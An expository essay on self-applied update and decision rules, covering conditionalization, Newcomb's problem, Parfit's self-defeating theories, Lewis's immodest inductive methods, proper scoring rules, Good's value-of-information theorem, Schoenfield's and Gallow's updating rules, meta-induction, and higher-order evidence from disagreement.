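# Updating on One's Own Reasoning, and Decision Procedures That Undermine Themselves

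## What it means for a rule to be applied to itself

An update rule is a method for changing one's beliefs when new evidence comes in, and a decision rule is a method for choosing what to do. Philosophers, statisticians and economists usually judge these rules by how they handle ordinary matters such as a medical test or a bet. But people also hold beliefs and make choices about which rule to follow, so a person can use her current rule to settle that question. The result is sometimes the same rule and sometimes a different one, in which case following her current rule would mean giving it up.

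The vocabulary for discussing such cases comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of degrees of belief, and from decision theory.

### Credences and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Her prior is the set of credences she holds before she gets the evidence being considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences should obey the axioms of probability, so credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities should sum to 1. The second is that credences should change by conditionalization, which means that when an agent learns e and nothing more, her new credence in h should equal her old credence in h given e.

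New Cr(h) = Cr(h | e) = Cr(h and e) / Cr(e), provided that Cr(e) is not 0

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Ann takes one without looking and tosses it. Her prior gives 1/2 to the two-headed coin, 1/4 to the fair coin landing heads and 1/4 to the fair coin landing tails. When the coin lands heads, she sets the tails possibility to 0 and scales up the other two by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Her credence that the coin is fair falls from 1/2 to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. The two-headed coin is still twice as probable as the fair coin landing heads, because both possibilities entail heads.

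Conditionalization alone does not make an agent a good learner. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, an agent who conditionalizes may become either more confident or less confident that the next will be black, depending on her prior.

### Acts, policies, and two kinds of uncertainty

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Suppose Ann values only money and, after seeing the toss, can accept or decline a bet that pays her $1 if the coin is two-headed and costs her $1 if it is fair. She has two possible acts but four possible policies: always accept, never accept, accept only on heads, and accept only on tails.

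She can work out what to do in two ways. She can wait for the toss, conditionalize, and then compare acts. After heads, accepting is worth 2/3 − 1/3, or about 33 cents, and after tails it is worth −$1, so she accepts on heads and declines on tails. Or she can compare whole policies in advance, using only her prior. Accepting only on heads is then worth 1/2 − 1/4, or 25 cents. Always accepting and never accepting are each worth nothing, and accepting only on tails loses 25 cents on average, so she again accepts on heads and declines on tails.

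The two methods lead to the same choice here because the payoff in each branch depends only on what Ann does in that branch. A branch is one of the courses of events that the prior allows, identified by what the agent observes in it. When someone has predicted what Ann will do, the payoff in one branch may depend on what she would have done in another, and the two methods can lead to different choices. Updateless decision theory, in which the agent always uses the prior to choose, is meant for such cases.

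Ann's doubt about her coin is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. Doubt about a distant digit of pi is computational uncertainty, which an agent could remove by calculating for longer without observing anything new. Much of the literature calls this logical uncertainty. The standard Bayesian framework has no place for it, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and the probability axioms therefore give it credence 1 from the start. An agent who satisfied the axioms perfectly would have nothing to learn by calculating.

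People do learn by reasoning alone, without new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that general relativity entails the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, the point of the planet's orbit nearest the sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years. Einstein collected no new data, but he rightly became more confident in his theory. This is a problem for conditionalization. If the rule applies only when new evidence arrives, it permits arbitrary changes of mind at other times, but if it forbids any change without new evidence, it forbids Einstein's.

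Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the contrast in general terms using two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to each button. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she has to reason about herself as part of it. She would need a way to combine logic with probability, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem.

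### Causal and evidential decision theory

Calculating an act's expected utility requires a probability for each state of the world if the agent performs that act, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the probability is the agent's ordinary conditional credence in each state S, given that she does act A.

Evidential expected utility of A = sum over states S of Cr(S | A) × U(A and S)

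Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several formulations, which agree in ordinary cases. In the simplest, David Lewis's, each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act. She cannot influence which K is true, so she weights each K by her unconditional credence in it.

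Causal expected utility of A = sum over hypotheses K of Cr(K) × U(A and K)

The formulas usually recommend the same act, since acts are usually evidence for exactly what they cause. They recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

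| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case for an agent who is 95 percent confident that the prediction is right. By the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000, or $950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or $51,000. So EDT favours one-boxing, as it would at any confidence above 50.05 percent. For the causal formula, let p be the agent's credence that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

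Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million, people who two-box usually leave with a thousand, and money was the only goal. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the one-boxers got more because they had better boxes in front of them, not because they chose better. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. Philosophers have not settled the matter after more than fifty years.

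The evidential formula is undefined for any act that an agent is certain she will not do. If she is certain that she will not do A, then Cr(A) is 0, and her credence in any state given A is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent who reasons about herself as part of the world may come to know what she will do, and she then has no value to assign to the alternatives. CDT avoids that division by treating the act as an intervention from outside, but it then needs an account of which causal relations to hold fixed.

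### What critics mean by self-undermining

A rule is self-endorsing if, by its own standard, no available rival ranks above it. Critics who say a rule undermines itself may mean any of three complaints.

A rule applied to itself may rank a rival above itself. Suppose a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor will examine her tomorrow, and that tonight she can train herself into a firm disposition to one-box. Her disposition will cause the prediction, so CDT now takes that effect into account. If the predictor is again 95 percent reliable, acquiring the disposition is worth $950,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $51,000. These are the same figures as in the earlier evidential calculation, but this time CDT yields them. CDT therefore gives her reason tonight to become someone who will not choose as CDT prescribes tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of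 Philosophy records the reply that cultivating the disposition is rational but one-boxing is still irrational, because the evaluation of an act takes the circumstances as they are, including any failure to prepare for them.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes the same split in a game between two identical programs. Each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector scores 3 and leaves the other with 0. The programs cannot influence each other, so a causal reasoner expects one more point from defecting than from cooperating, however likely the other is to cooperate. Both therefore defect and score 1. A programmer who writes the code before it is copied should therefore not write CDT into it. But if she can alter one program after the copying and before the play, defection is the better instruction, since the change no longer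 affects the other program. Whether a rule ranks a rival above itself can thus depend on when the agent uses it to compare them. A similar question arises for update rules, with accuracy in place of payoff. Lewis called a method immodest if it estimates itself to be at least as accurate as any rival.

A different complaint is that following a rule can produce evidence against the rule's own output, even when no rival rule is involved. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent may take one of three boxes. A transparent box holds £100. A predictor has filled the other two: £120 in the red and £130 in the green if it foresaw red; £90 in the red and £70 in the green if it foresaw green; and £100 in each if it foresaw transparent. If the agent has equal credence in the three predictions, red has the highest causal expected utility, about £103 against £100 for each of the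 others, so she leans towards red. But her leaning is evidence that the predictor foresaw red, in which case the green box holds £10 more than the red. She has applied CDT throughout, and its verdict changed because applying it changed the credences it uses. Beliefs can behave similarly, as when someone reasons her way to a confident answer and then realises that people in her condition usually get such reasoning wrong.

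Finally, a critic may mean only that people who follow the rule do badly at achieving its aims. In *Reasons and Persons*, the standard treatment, Parfit (1984) called a theory indirectly individually self-defeating when a person who tries to achieve its aims will, on the whole, achieve them less well. His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person's supremely rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible. He set aside the thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and keeps landing in prison, because that thief follows the theory badly. The interesting cases are those in which a person never chooses what is worse for her, but is worse off because she is disposed to choose that way.

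Parfit imagined a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other motorist will take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The driver never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The motorist can tell, and the driver spends the night in the desert. He cannot avoid this by deciding to pay, because he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do.

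Parfit denied that such cases refute the self-interest theory. According to the theory, the driver's disposition is supremely rational, but the theory does not require him to have it. It requires him to do whatever will make his life go best, including becoming trustworthy if he can. Similarly, a doctor is not to blame if a patient ignores advice to move to a healthier climate and dies. Parfit also held that any plausible theory will sometimes recommend irrationality. For example, a man whose family is threatened by an armed robber might do best to take a drug that makes him temporarily insane and so immune to threats.

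*Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) disputes Parfit's claim that there need be nothing wrong with the self-interest theory if it defeats itself only indirectly. Adams argued that the theory evaluates dispositions as well as acts, and that people with the disposition it counts as most rational do worse because they have it. He gave the example of people who try to change their disposition and cannot. They are as rational as the theory allows, in both act and disposition, and they suffer for it by the theory's own measure. Adams expected Parfit to answer that only the consequences of acts count, and he thought that claim needed an argument. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's parallel claim about moral theories.

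Adams's objection is strong against a theory that evaluates dispositions. It has less force against CDT taken purely as a test of acts, which implies only that taking both boxes is better once they are filled, not that the two-boxer's character is ideal. Bad results alone also do not show that a rule ranks a rival above itself. The agent must be able to choose her disposition or her rule, and her present rule must favour the change. Parfit's driver meets this condition if he can make himself trustworthy before he sets out, and Parfit accepted that the self-interest theory might even require a person to stop believing it.

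How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. A philosopher who wants a standard for judging acts can accept that it is sometimes better to be a person who falls short of it. This is harder to accept for someone designing an agent or planning her own future conduct, because an agent that can revise its rule will not keep one that it ranks below another. Can such an agent apply its updating rule to the rule itself and get a consistent answer? If it avoids the conflict by judging everything from its prior and never updating, can it still learn about the world or from its own calculations?

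## Whether a method of updating rates itself above its rivals

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis considered how someone should choose a method for drawing conclusions about unobserved things from a sample. She would like the most accurate method, but she could identify it for certain only if she already knew the facts she wants it to estimate. So she has to estimate how accurate each method is, which itself requires an inductive method. Lewis compared her to a consumer who finds that every consumer magazine has published a ranking of the consumer magazines, and who must know which one to read before she can use a ranking to choose.

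Lewis's test is whether a method is immodest, meaning that someone who relies on it does not estimate any rival to be more accurate. The result depends on which rivals she considers, how she measures accuracy and what evidence she has.

David Lewis argued that nobody can stably trust a "modest" inductive method, meaning one that rates a rival above itself. Suppose *Consumer Bulletin* rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable. A reader who trusts *Consumer Bulletin* completely should follow its advice, but then she no longer trusts it completely. Similarly, someone who trusts a modest method and wants accuracy should switch to the rival it ranks highest, and if that one is modest too, she should switch again. Adam Elga later applied this argument to rules for responding to disagreement.

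Lewis concluded that passing this test, which he called immodesty, is necessary for an acceptable method but far from sufficient. He borrowed the example of a crystal-gazer who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees that it is.

### Carnap's lambda-methods

Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose every member of a population belongs to one of k kinds, and a sample of s members contains s_i of kind i. The lambda-method with parameter λ gives this credence that the next member will be of kind i:

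C_λ(next is of kind i | sample) = (s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

This is the frequency of kind i in the real sample enlarged by λ imaginary members, which are divided equally among the kinds. λ can take any value from 0 to infinity, and higher values make the method respond more cautiously to experience. For an urn of red and black balls, the credence that the next ball is red is as follows.

| λ | After 1 red in 1 | After 7 red in 10 | After 70 red in 100 |
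|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For accuracy, Lewis used a measure of Carnap's. It takes a method's estimates of how common each kind is, based on samples of some fixed size, and averages the squares of their errors. Someone who uses C_λ can then work out which value of the parameter has the highest estimated accuracy. Lewis showed that it is

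λ' = (1 − Q) / (Q − 1/k)

where Q is the value she expects, given her sample, for the sum of the squared frequencies of the k kinds in the whole population. If every member is of one kind, that sum is 1. If the kinds are equally common, it is 1/k. The formula makes intuitive sense, because a small sample is an excellent guide to a population that is all of one kind and a poor guide to an evenly mixed one. The more uniform she expects the population to be, the less caution she should want in her method. Her own method is immodest when λ' equals λ.

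Lewis proved that, for any given sample, exactly one lambda-method meets this condition. If the sample is empty or contains members of only one kind, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0, which Lewis thought no reasonable person would adopt. A person who follows that method and has seen one red ball is certain that the next will be red. Before she has seen any balls, she is certain that any two have the same colour. Her method still supports itself, because she expects a uniform population, which makes Q equal to 1 and λ' equal to 0.

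If only immodest lambda-methods are acceptable, then someone with an empty or uniform sample has no acceptable method. Lewis called this a severe form of scepticism. The ordinary sceptic denies that there is good reason to adopt any particular inductive method, whereas this argument gives a reason against adopting each of them. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested looking beyond the lambda-methods or, preferably, changing the measure of accuracy. He considered changing it to count only samples that include the members already observed, since errors in cases that cannot arise seem not to matter, but found that this did not help when there was no evidence.

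Stephen Spielman objected that an estimate of a method's accuracy should ignore how the method would do in circumstances that the evidence rules out. In a reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis reported Spielman's proof that with this change every lambda-method is immodest on any evidence. Lewis presented the change as a proposed remedy for his own result, and he repeated that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust. Spielman's proof removes the sceptical conclusion, but it also means that testing for immodesty cannot help anyone choose a value of λ. Lewis had said in 1971 that requiring immodesty would achieve nothing if every method were immodest.

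### Measures that let a credence endorse itself

The measure of accuracy matters even for a single credence. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and uses it to calculate how far from the truth she should expect various credences to be. The truth counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

| Credence in rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
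| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If Ann's credence in rain is 0.7, she expects it to have a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. In general, someone with credence p expects a credence of x to have a squared error of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest when x equals p. So if Ann wants to minimize squared error, she has no reason to change her credence. If she wants to minimize absolute error, she expects to do better by becoming certain of rain, though she has learned nothing new about the weather.

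A scoring rule assigns a credence function an accuracy score in each possible state of the world. The rule is strictly proper if every probability function gives itself a higher expected score than it gives any other credence function. If lower error counts as higher accuracy, squared error is strictly proper but absolute error is not.

A sceptic may suspect that this rigs the test, since a strictly proper rule guarantees that coherent credences will endorse themselves. Lewis openly reasoned in this direction, and thought that if dropping a measure easily solved his problem, that was a rather good reason to drop it. There is also an independent case against absolute error. If Ann knows that a coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should plainly be 0.7. She should prefer certainty if she goes by absolute error, so absolute error does not measure what she wants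 from her beliefs. This defence does not cover every coherent set of credences. An astrologer's credences can obey the probability axioms, and a strictly proper rule will make them self-endorsing too.

### Plans for responding to evidence

Credences that endorse themselves today do not settle how to change them tomorrow. For that, an agent has to compare plans, each of which assigns a new set of credences to every proposition she might learn. Such a plan is a policy for belief instead of action. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalization is the plan with the highest expected accuracy. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, spells out what the proof requires:

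- The agent's prior obeys the probability axioms. The simplest version of the proof also assumes finitely many possibilities.
- She measures accuracy by a strictly proper scoring rule, and ranks plans by their expected accuracy according to her prior.
- The propositions she might learn form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true.
- She is certain that whatever she learns will be true.
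- A plan prescribes the same credences in any two states in which she learns the same thing. Otherwise the best plan would be to believe all and only the truths.
- She adopts the credences that the plan assigns to a proposition if, and only if, that is the proposition she learns.

Write U(E) for the credences that plan U assigns to learning E, and A(c, s) for the accuracy of credences c in state s. The expected accuracy of the plan is

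sum over E of Cr(E) × [sum over states s in E of Cr(s | E) × A(U(E), s)]

The part in square brackets is the accuracy that someone with the credences Cr(· | E) would expect from U(E). Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, this expected accuracy is highest when U(E) is Cr(· | E). The agent can choose U(E) separately for each E, so the best plan is to adopt Cr(· | E) on learning E, which is conditionalization.

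Ann's drawer, which holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, gives a small example. If she plans to conditionalize on the toss, her credence that the coin is fair will go from 1/2 to 1/3 after heads or to 1 after tails, and her expected squared error is 1/6. Her expected squared error is 1/4 if she plans to stay at 1/2 whatever happens, or if she plans to become certain after heads that the coin has two heads.

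Without strict propriety, the argument supports a different rule. As Schoenfield explains, under Greaves and Wallace's more general result, the agent should find her conditional credences and then adopt whichever credences have the highest expected accuracy according to them. If Ann measured accuracy by absolute error and her conditional credence in the fair coin were 1/3, she would adopt a credence of 0.

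Brett Topey accepts that the proof is valid but asks what philosophical conclusions it supports. One limit is that the ranking of plans always comes from some prior. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, discusses a prior of Carnap's that gives every possible sequence of events the same probability. An agent who starts from that prior never learns anything about the future from the past, but conditionalization is still her best plan by her own estimate.

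The proof also compares plans before the evidence arrives. Suppose Ann planned to conditionalize, but when the coin lands heads she rules out tails and leaves her credence in the fair coin at 1/2. Her new credences obey the probability axioms, so by any strictly proper measure they have the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. She has departed from the plan that had the highest expected accuracy on her prior, but checking the expected accuracy of her present credences will not reveal the mistake. Anyone who criticises her has to explain why she should now follow her earlier plan.

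### Free information and expected future credence

A similar argument applies to choices. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who conditionalizes never lowers her expected utility by gathering free information before she acts. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) credits L. J. Savage with the same result in 1954, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

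The proof compares two quantities. EU(A | E) is the expected utility of act A calculated with the agent's credences given E.

Value of acting now = highest value, over acts A, of [sum over E of Cr(E) × EU(A | E)]

Value of learning first = sum over E of Cr(E) × [highest value, over acts A, of EU(A | E)]

An agent who acts now must choose the same act for every E. If she learns first, she can choose a different act for each E, or still choose the same one if that is best. So learning first is never worth less, and it is worth more if some possible discovery would make a different act better than the one she would choose now. This is why Ann's bet on the two-headed coin was worth 25 cents if she saw the toss first and nothing if she didn't.

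*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a related proof by Brown, which holds the evidence fixed and compares updating rules by the acts they lead to. Given evidence E, the act that conditionalization leads to has at least as much expected utility, by the credences conditional on E, as the act that any other rule leads to. Weighting each comparison by Cr(E) and summing over the possible evidence shows that no updating rule has higher expected utility than conditionalization. Sometimes another rule does equally well because it leads to the same acts.

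Good's theorem also holds only under several assumptions. Getting the information must take no money or time and cause no distress. The agent must be certain that she will learn the true member of a partition, conditionalize on it and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Getting the information must not change the states or the payoffs, and the probability of each state must not depend on which act she chooses. Graves relaxed one requirement by proving the result for agents who become more confident of something without becoming certain of it, and who update by Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion clearly false and attributes the problem to the proof's presuppositions.

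Newcomb's problem shows what can go wrong when acts are evidence about states. Suppose an evidential decision theorist may look into the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has taken into account whether she will look. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because by then only the extra $1,000 depends on her choice. A predictor who is right 95 percent of the time has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Looking is therefore worth $51,000 to her, while choosing without looking is worth $950,000, so she would pay a large sum to avoid seeing into the box.

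An agent who plans to conditionalize on a partition also satisfies Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, according to which her present credence in h should equal the credence she expects to have later. The reason is a piece of arithmetic:

Cr(h) = sum over E of Cr(E) × Cr(h | E)

Ann has a 3/4 chance of seeing heads and ending with a credence of 1/3 in the fair coin, and a 1/4 chance of seeing tails and ending with a credence of 1. The average is 1/2, which is her credence now. She may expect her credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

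The principle is wrong for someone who expects her judgement to get worse. If Ann knows that after four drinks she will be sure she can drive safely, she should not be sure now that she will be able to. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, restricts the principle to experiments that the agent is about to carry out, for which she has an updating plan, and in which she will lose no evidence. He notes that beliefs about who or where one is still cause problems for the principle, and he sets them aside.

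### Learning something without learning that one has learned it

All these results assume that the propositions an agent might learn exclude one another. Schoenfield argues that this assumption can easily fail for a rational person. Someone about to turn on the radio may think that she might learn only that it is raining in Singapore, and also that it might be raining there without her learning it. The proposition she might learn can therefore be true when she learns something else.

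The assumption still faces problems if what she learns is only that the radio is reporting rain, or that she seems to hear such a report. The radio may report rain while she hears only static, and she may fail to notice features of her own experience, such as the newsreader's accent. Small children also seem to learn about the world before they can think about their experiences at all. Rescuing the assumption would require claiming that rational people are certain in advance that they will learn only about their own experience, and that they will never miss any feature of it that they could have learned about.

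Gallow uses a game with three cups to show what happens to a conditionalizer when the assumption fails. A ball is equally likely to be under any of the cups. Ann has guessed cup 2, and she knows Bonnie will lift an empty cup other than that one. Suppose Ann will learn only that the ball is not under cup 1, or only that it is not under cup 3. These propositions overlap, since both are true if the ball is under cup 2. If she conditionalizes on either, her credence that the ball is under cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

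She can foresee this before Bonnie touches a cup, so she violates the reflection principle. Gallow argues that if a better-informed version of herself is certain to have a credence of 1/2, she should adopt that credence now. But then she is not conditionalizing, because conditionalizing would raise her credence again when Bonnie lifted the cup. Free information can also harm her. Suppose that after the cup is lifted, she will be offered a bet that wins $1 if the ball is under cup 2 and loses 90 cents if it is not. She will accept, since the bet will then look worth 5 cents. By her present credences it loses about 27 cents on average, so she should prefer not to watch.

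The problem gets worse if she can repeat the procedure. In an example that Gallow takes from Salow, a person who would like to be popular has a credence of 1/3 that he is. He asks a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if he is popular and otherwise to choose at random between the other cups. The friend then shows him an empty cup, but never cup 2. He conditionalizes, which raises his credence that he is popular to 1/2. Repeating the experiment raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not he is popular. Gallow calls this self-delusion and holds that no sensible theory of rational belief can allow it.

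Schoenfield's solution is that an agent who learns P should conditionalize on L(P), the proposition that P is the strongest thing she has learned. She can learn only one strongest proposition at a time, so the propositions L(P), L(Q) and so on form a partition even when P and Q overlap. Greaves and Wallace's proof then applies to that partition, and conditionalizing on L(P) is the plan with the highest expected accuracy. When the original assumptions hold, the agent regards P and L(P) as equivalent, so Schoenfield's rule is the same as ordinary conditionalization.

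In the cup game, suppose Bonnie chooses at random when cups 1 and 3 are both empty. If the ball is under cup 2, Ann has an even chance of learning that it is not under cup 1. If it is under cup 3, she is certain to learn this. So when she conditionalizes on having learned this, her credence in cup 2 stays at 1/3 and her credence in cup 3 rises to 2/3.

The rule is demanding because it requires the agent to be certain of what she has learned, even though she may not be able to tell what that is. Aaron Bronfman proposed considering only the plans that an agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that ordinary conditionalization already demands certainty in everything that one's evidence entails, and that replacing P with L(P) is just another operation on what the agent has learned. Schoenfield also doubts that Bronfman's restriction can work. If it depends on what the agent believes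 she can do, it gives the wrong result for a mother who rationally but wrongly believes that she cannot help being certain that her child is the best player on the team. She would be required to be certain of this even if her evidence showed that the child had a mediocre season.

Schoenfield's reply is convincing if the question is how an ideal reasoner would process information. But an agent who knows that she sometimes responds incorrectly to her experience still needs a plan, and Gallow's rule is meant for her. He imagines a person in a room with a screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the button with that number. Each button changes her credences, which appear on a display outside the room. Her hand shakes, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without realising it. She can decide in advance what each button will do, but she cannot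 be sure of pressing the right one.

Write T_f for the proposition that experience has taught her f and nothing more, and U_e for the proposition that she has updated as if it had taught her e. Gallow's rule for the credences that she should adopt when she updates on e is

New Cr(h) = sum over f of Cr(h | T_f) × Cr(T_f | U_e)

She asks what experience is likely to have taught her, given that she ended up making this update, and averages her credences conditional on each possibility.

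Suppose the hand of a clock is equally likely to be at any of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. Ann will learn from experience where it is, but she has only an 80 percent chance of updating on the correct position, and a 10 percent chance of updating on each neighbouring one. Her prior chance of updating on position 2 is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.25. The chance that the hand is at 2 and she updates on 2 is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. So if she updates on 2, her credence should be 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 that the hand is at 2, 0.1 for each of positions 1 and 3, and 0 for position 4.

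If she instead planned to become certain of whichever position she updated on, she would be wrong one time in five. The expected sum of the squared errors of her credences in the four positions is 0.40 for that plan and 0.34 for Gallow's. His rule also satisfies the reflection principle here. Her credence in position 2 will be 0.8 with probability 1/4, 0.1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, which averages to her original 0.25.

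Gallow proves that his rule has the highest expected accuracy among the plans he counts as available, provided that the accuracy measure is strictly proper, adds up the accuracy of separate credences, and scores each credence only by its value and whether the proposition is true. If an agent is certain that she will respond correctly, his rule gives the same result as Schoenfield's. Gallow calls such an agent immodest, though Lewis uses the word differently. The two rules' proponents therefore disagree less about accuracy than about what the agent can choose. Schoenfield lets her choose the credences that follow each experience, while Gallow lets her choose only what each button does. Gallow concedes that if the button pressed could itself count as her evidence, a different plan would be best, one that made her certain which button she had pressed.

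### Following whichever method has done best

An agent who cannot decide which method to trust might use what Schurz calls meta-induction. She bases her own prediction on the predictions and past success of all the methods she has access to. These may include Carnap's rules, Bayesian updating from various priors, guesswork and the announcements of a clairvoyant.

She cannot simply copy whichever method has done best so far. A hostile forecaster could build up a good record and start making mistakes as soon as she copied him, and a group of such forecasters could drive her rate of success to zero. Schurz's preferred version takes a weighted average of the predictions instead. In each round a method earns 1 minus its loss, where the loss measures its error on a scale from 0 to 1. With m methods, the weight of each after n rounds is

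weight = exp(η × total score so far), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

Suppose two methods have total scores of 80 and 60 after 99 rounds. Then η is about 0.235, and the better method has about 111 times the weight of the other.

Schurz uses theorems from machine learning to show that this strategy does nearly as well as the best method in the pool, whatever happens. With m methods in the pool, its average score after n rounds is at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n) below the best method's. For ten methods this is about 0.085 after a thousand rounds and 0.027 after ten thousand. The guarantee assumes that the agent may predict an average of the methods' predictions, and that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss of the predictions it combines. The pool may grow over time, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. Logical inductors, which assign credences to logical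 sentences, also have a guarantee that compares them with a class of rivals.

The theorem gives an undecided person a way around Lewis's dilemma. Lewis's chooser needs an inductive method to estimate how accurate each candidate method will be, and different methods produce different estimates. The theorem's bound holds for every possible sequence of events, so an inductivist and a clairvoyant can both check the proof as long as they agree on how to score predictions, even if they disagree about what is likely to happen.

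The guarantee is also limited, because the meta-inductivist will do badly if every method in the pool is bad. She also needs a long series of predictions whose results she can check, so the theorem is of little use for a question that arises only once. Schurz notes that other versions of meta-induction do equally well in the long run, and that some do better at first in particular environments, so the theorem does not single out one strategy.

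Someone who already trusts a method has less reason to adopt meta-induction. Suppose a Bayesian conditionalizes on everything she observes, including the other methods' predictions, and measures accuracy by a strictly proper rule. She will expect her own credences to be more accurate than any average that differs from them, so by her estimate she should not switch to meta-induction. Schurz's theorem shows only that if her method is in the pool, switching would reduce her accuracy by at most the amount in the bound, even if her estimate is right.

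## Rules for responding to doubt about one's own reasoning

Gallow's rule is a plan that an agent makes beforehand, in case she misreads her experience. People often learn that they may have made a mistake only after they have reached a conclusion. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield (2025) adapts Adam Elga's example of a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia. Her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to fly on to Los Angeles instead. Her credence that she does is 0.5 until she reads the gauges and does the calculations, after which she is confident that she has enough. Then ground control warns her that for the past several minutes she has had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at this kind of problem. Ground control is wrong and she has reasoned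 well, but she has every reason to believe the warning.

The gauge readings are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. The warning is higher-order evidence, evidence about how reliable her reasoning is. It contains no information about the fuel tank, yet it seems she should go back to a credence of about 0.5. She cannot dismiss the warning by pointing out that the readings support her conclusion, since that is the judgement the warning calls into question.

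Philosophers disagree about this case, and *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes several positions. On defeat views, the readings no longer justify the pilot's confidence once she has heard the warning. On the right-reasons view, she should go on believing what the readings in fact support, and she would be mistaken to accept that she had reasoned badly. Level-splitters think she could be justified both in her confidence about the fuel and in believing that this confidence is unjustified.

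### The conciliatory rule

Disagreement is a common source of higher-order evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the weather from the same data, and Ann knows Ben is as reliable as she is. Her credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.9 and his is 0.1. At least one of them has misjudged the data, and apart from the disagreement itself, she has no reason to think it was Ben. Conciliationists hold that she should move towards his credence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, called one version of this position the equal weight view. On this view, she should give his conclusion the same weight as her own, most simply by averaging their credences to get 0.5. She should do so even if she judged the data correctly, because comparing her answer with Ben's gives her no evidence that she did.

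In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (collected in *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield 2010), Elga (2007) argues that a conciliationist should move toward another person's opinion only when it gives her new information. This is his reply to the objection that she will end up conceding everything to anyone stubborn enough. Suppose Ben keeps repeating that his credence is 0.1. Ann need not keep splitting the difference until she agrees with him. Once she knows that he is stubborn, she can predict that he will repeat himself, so the repetition should not move her.

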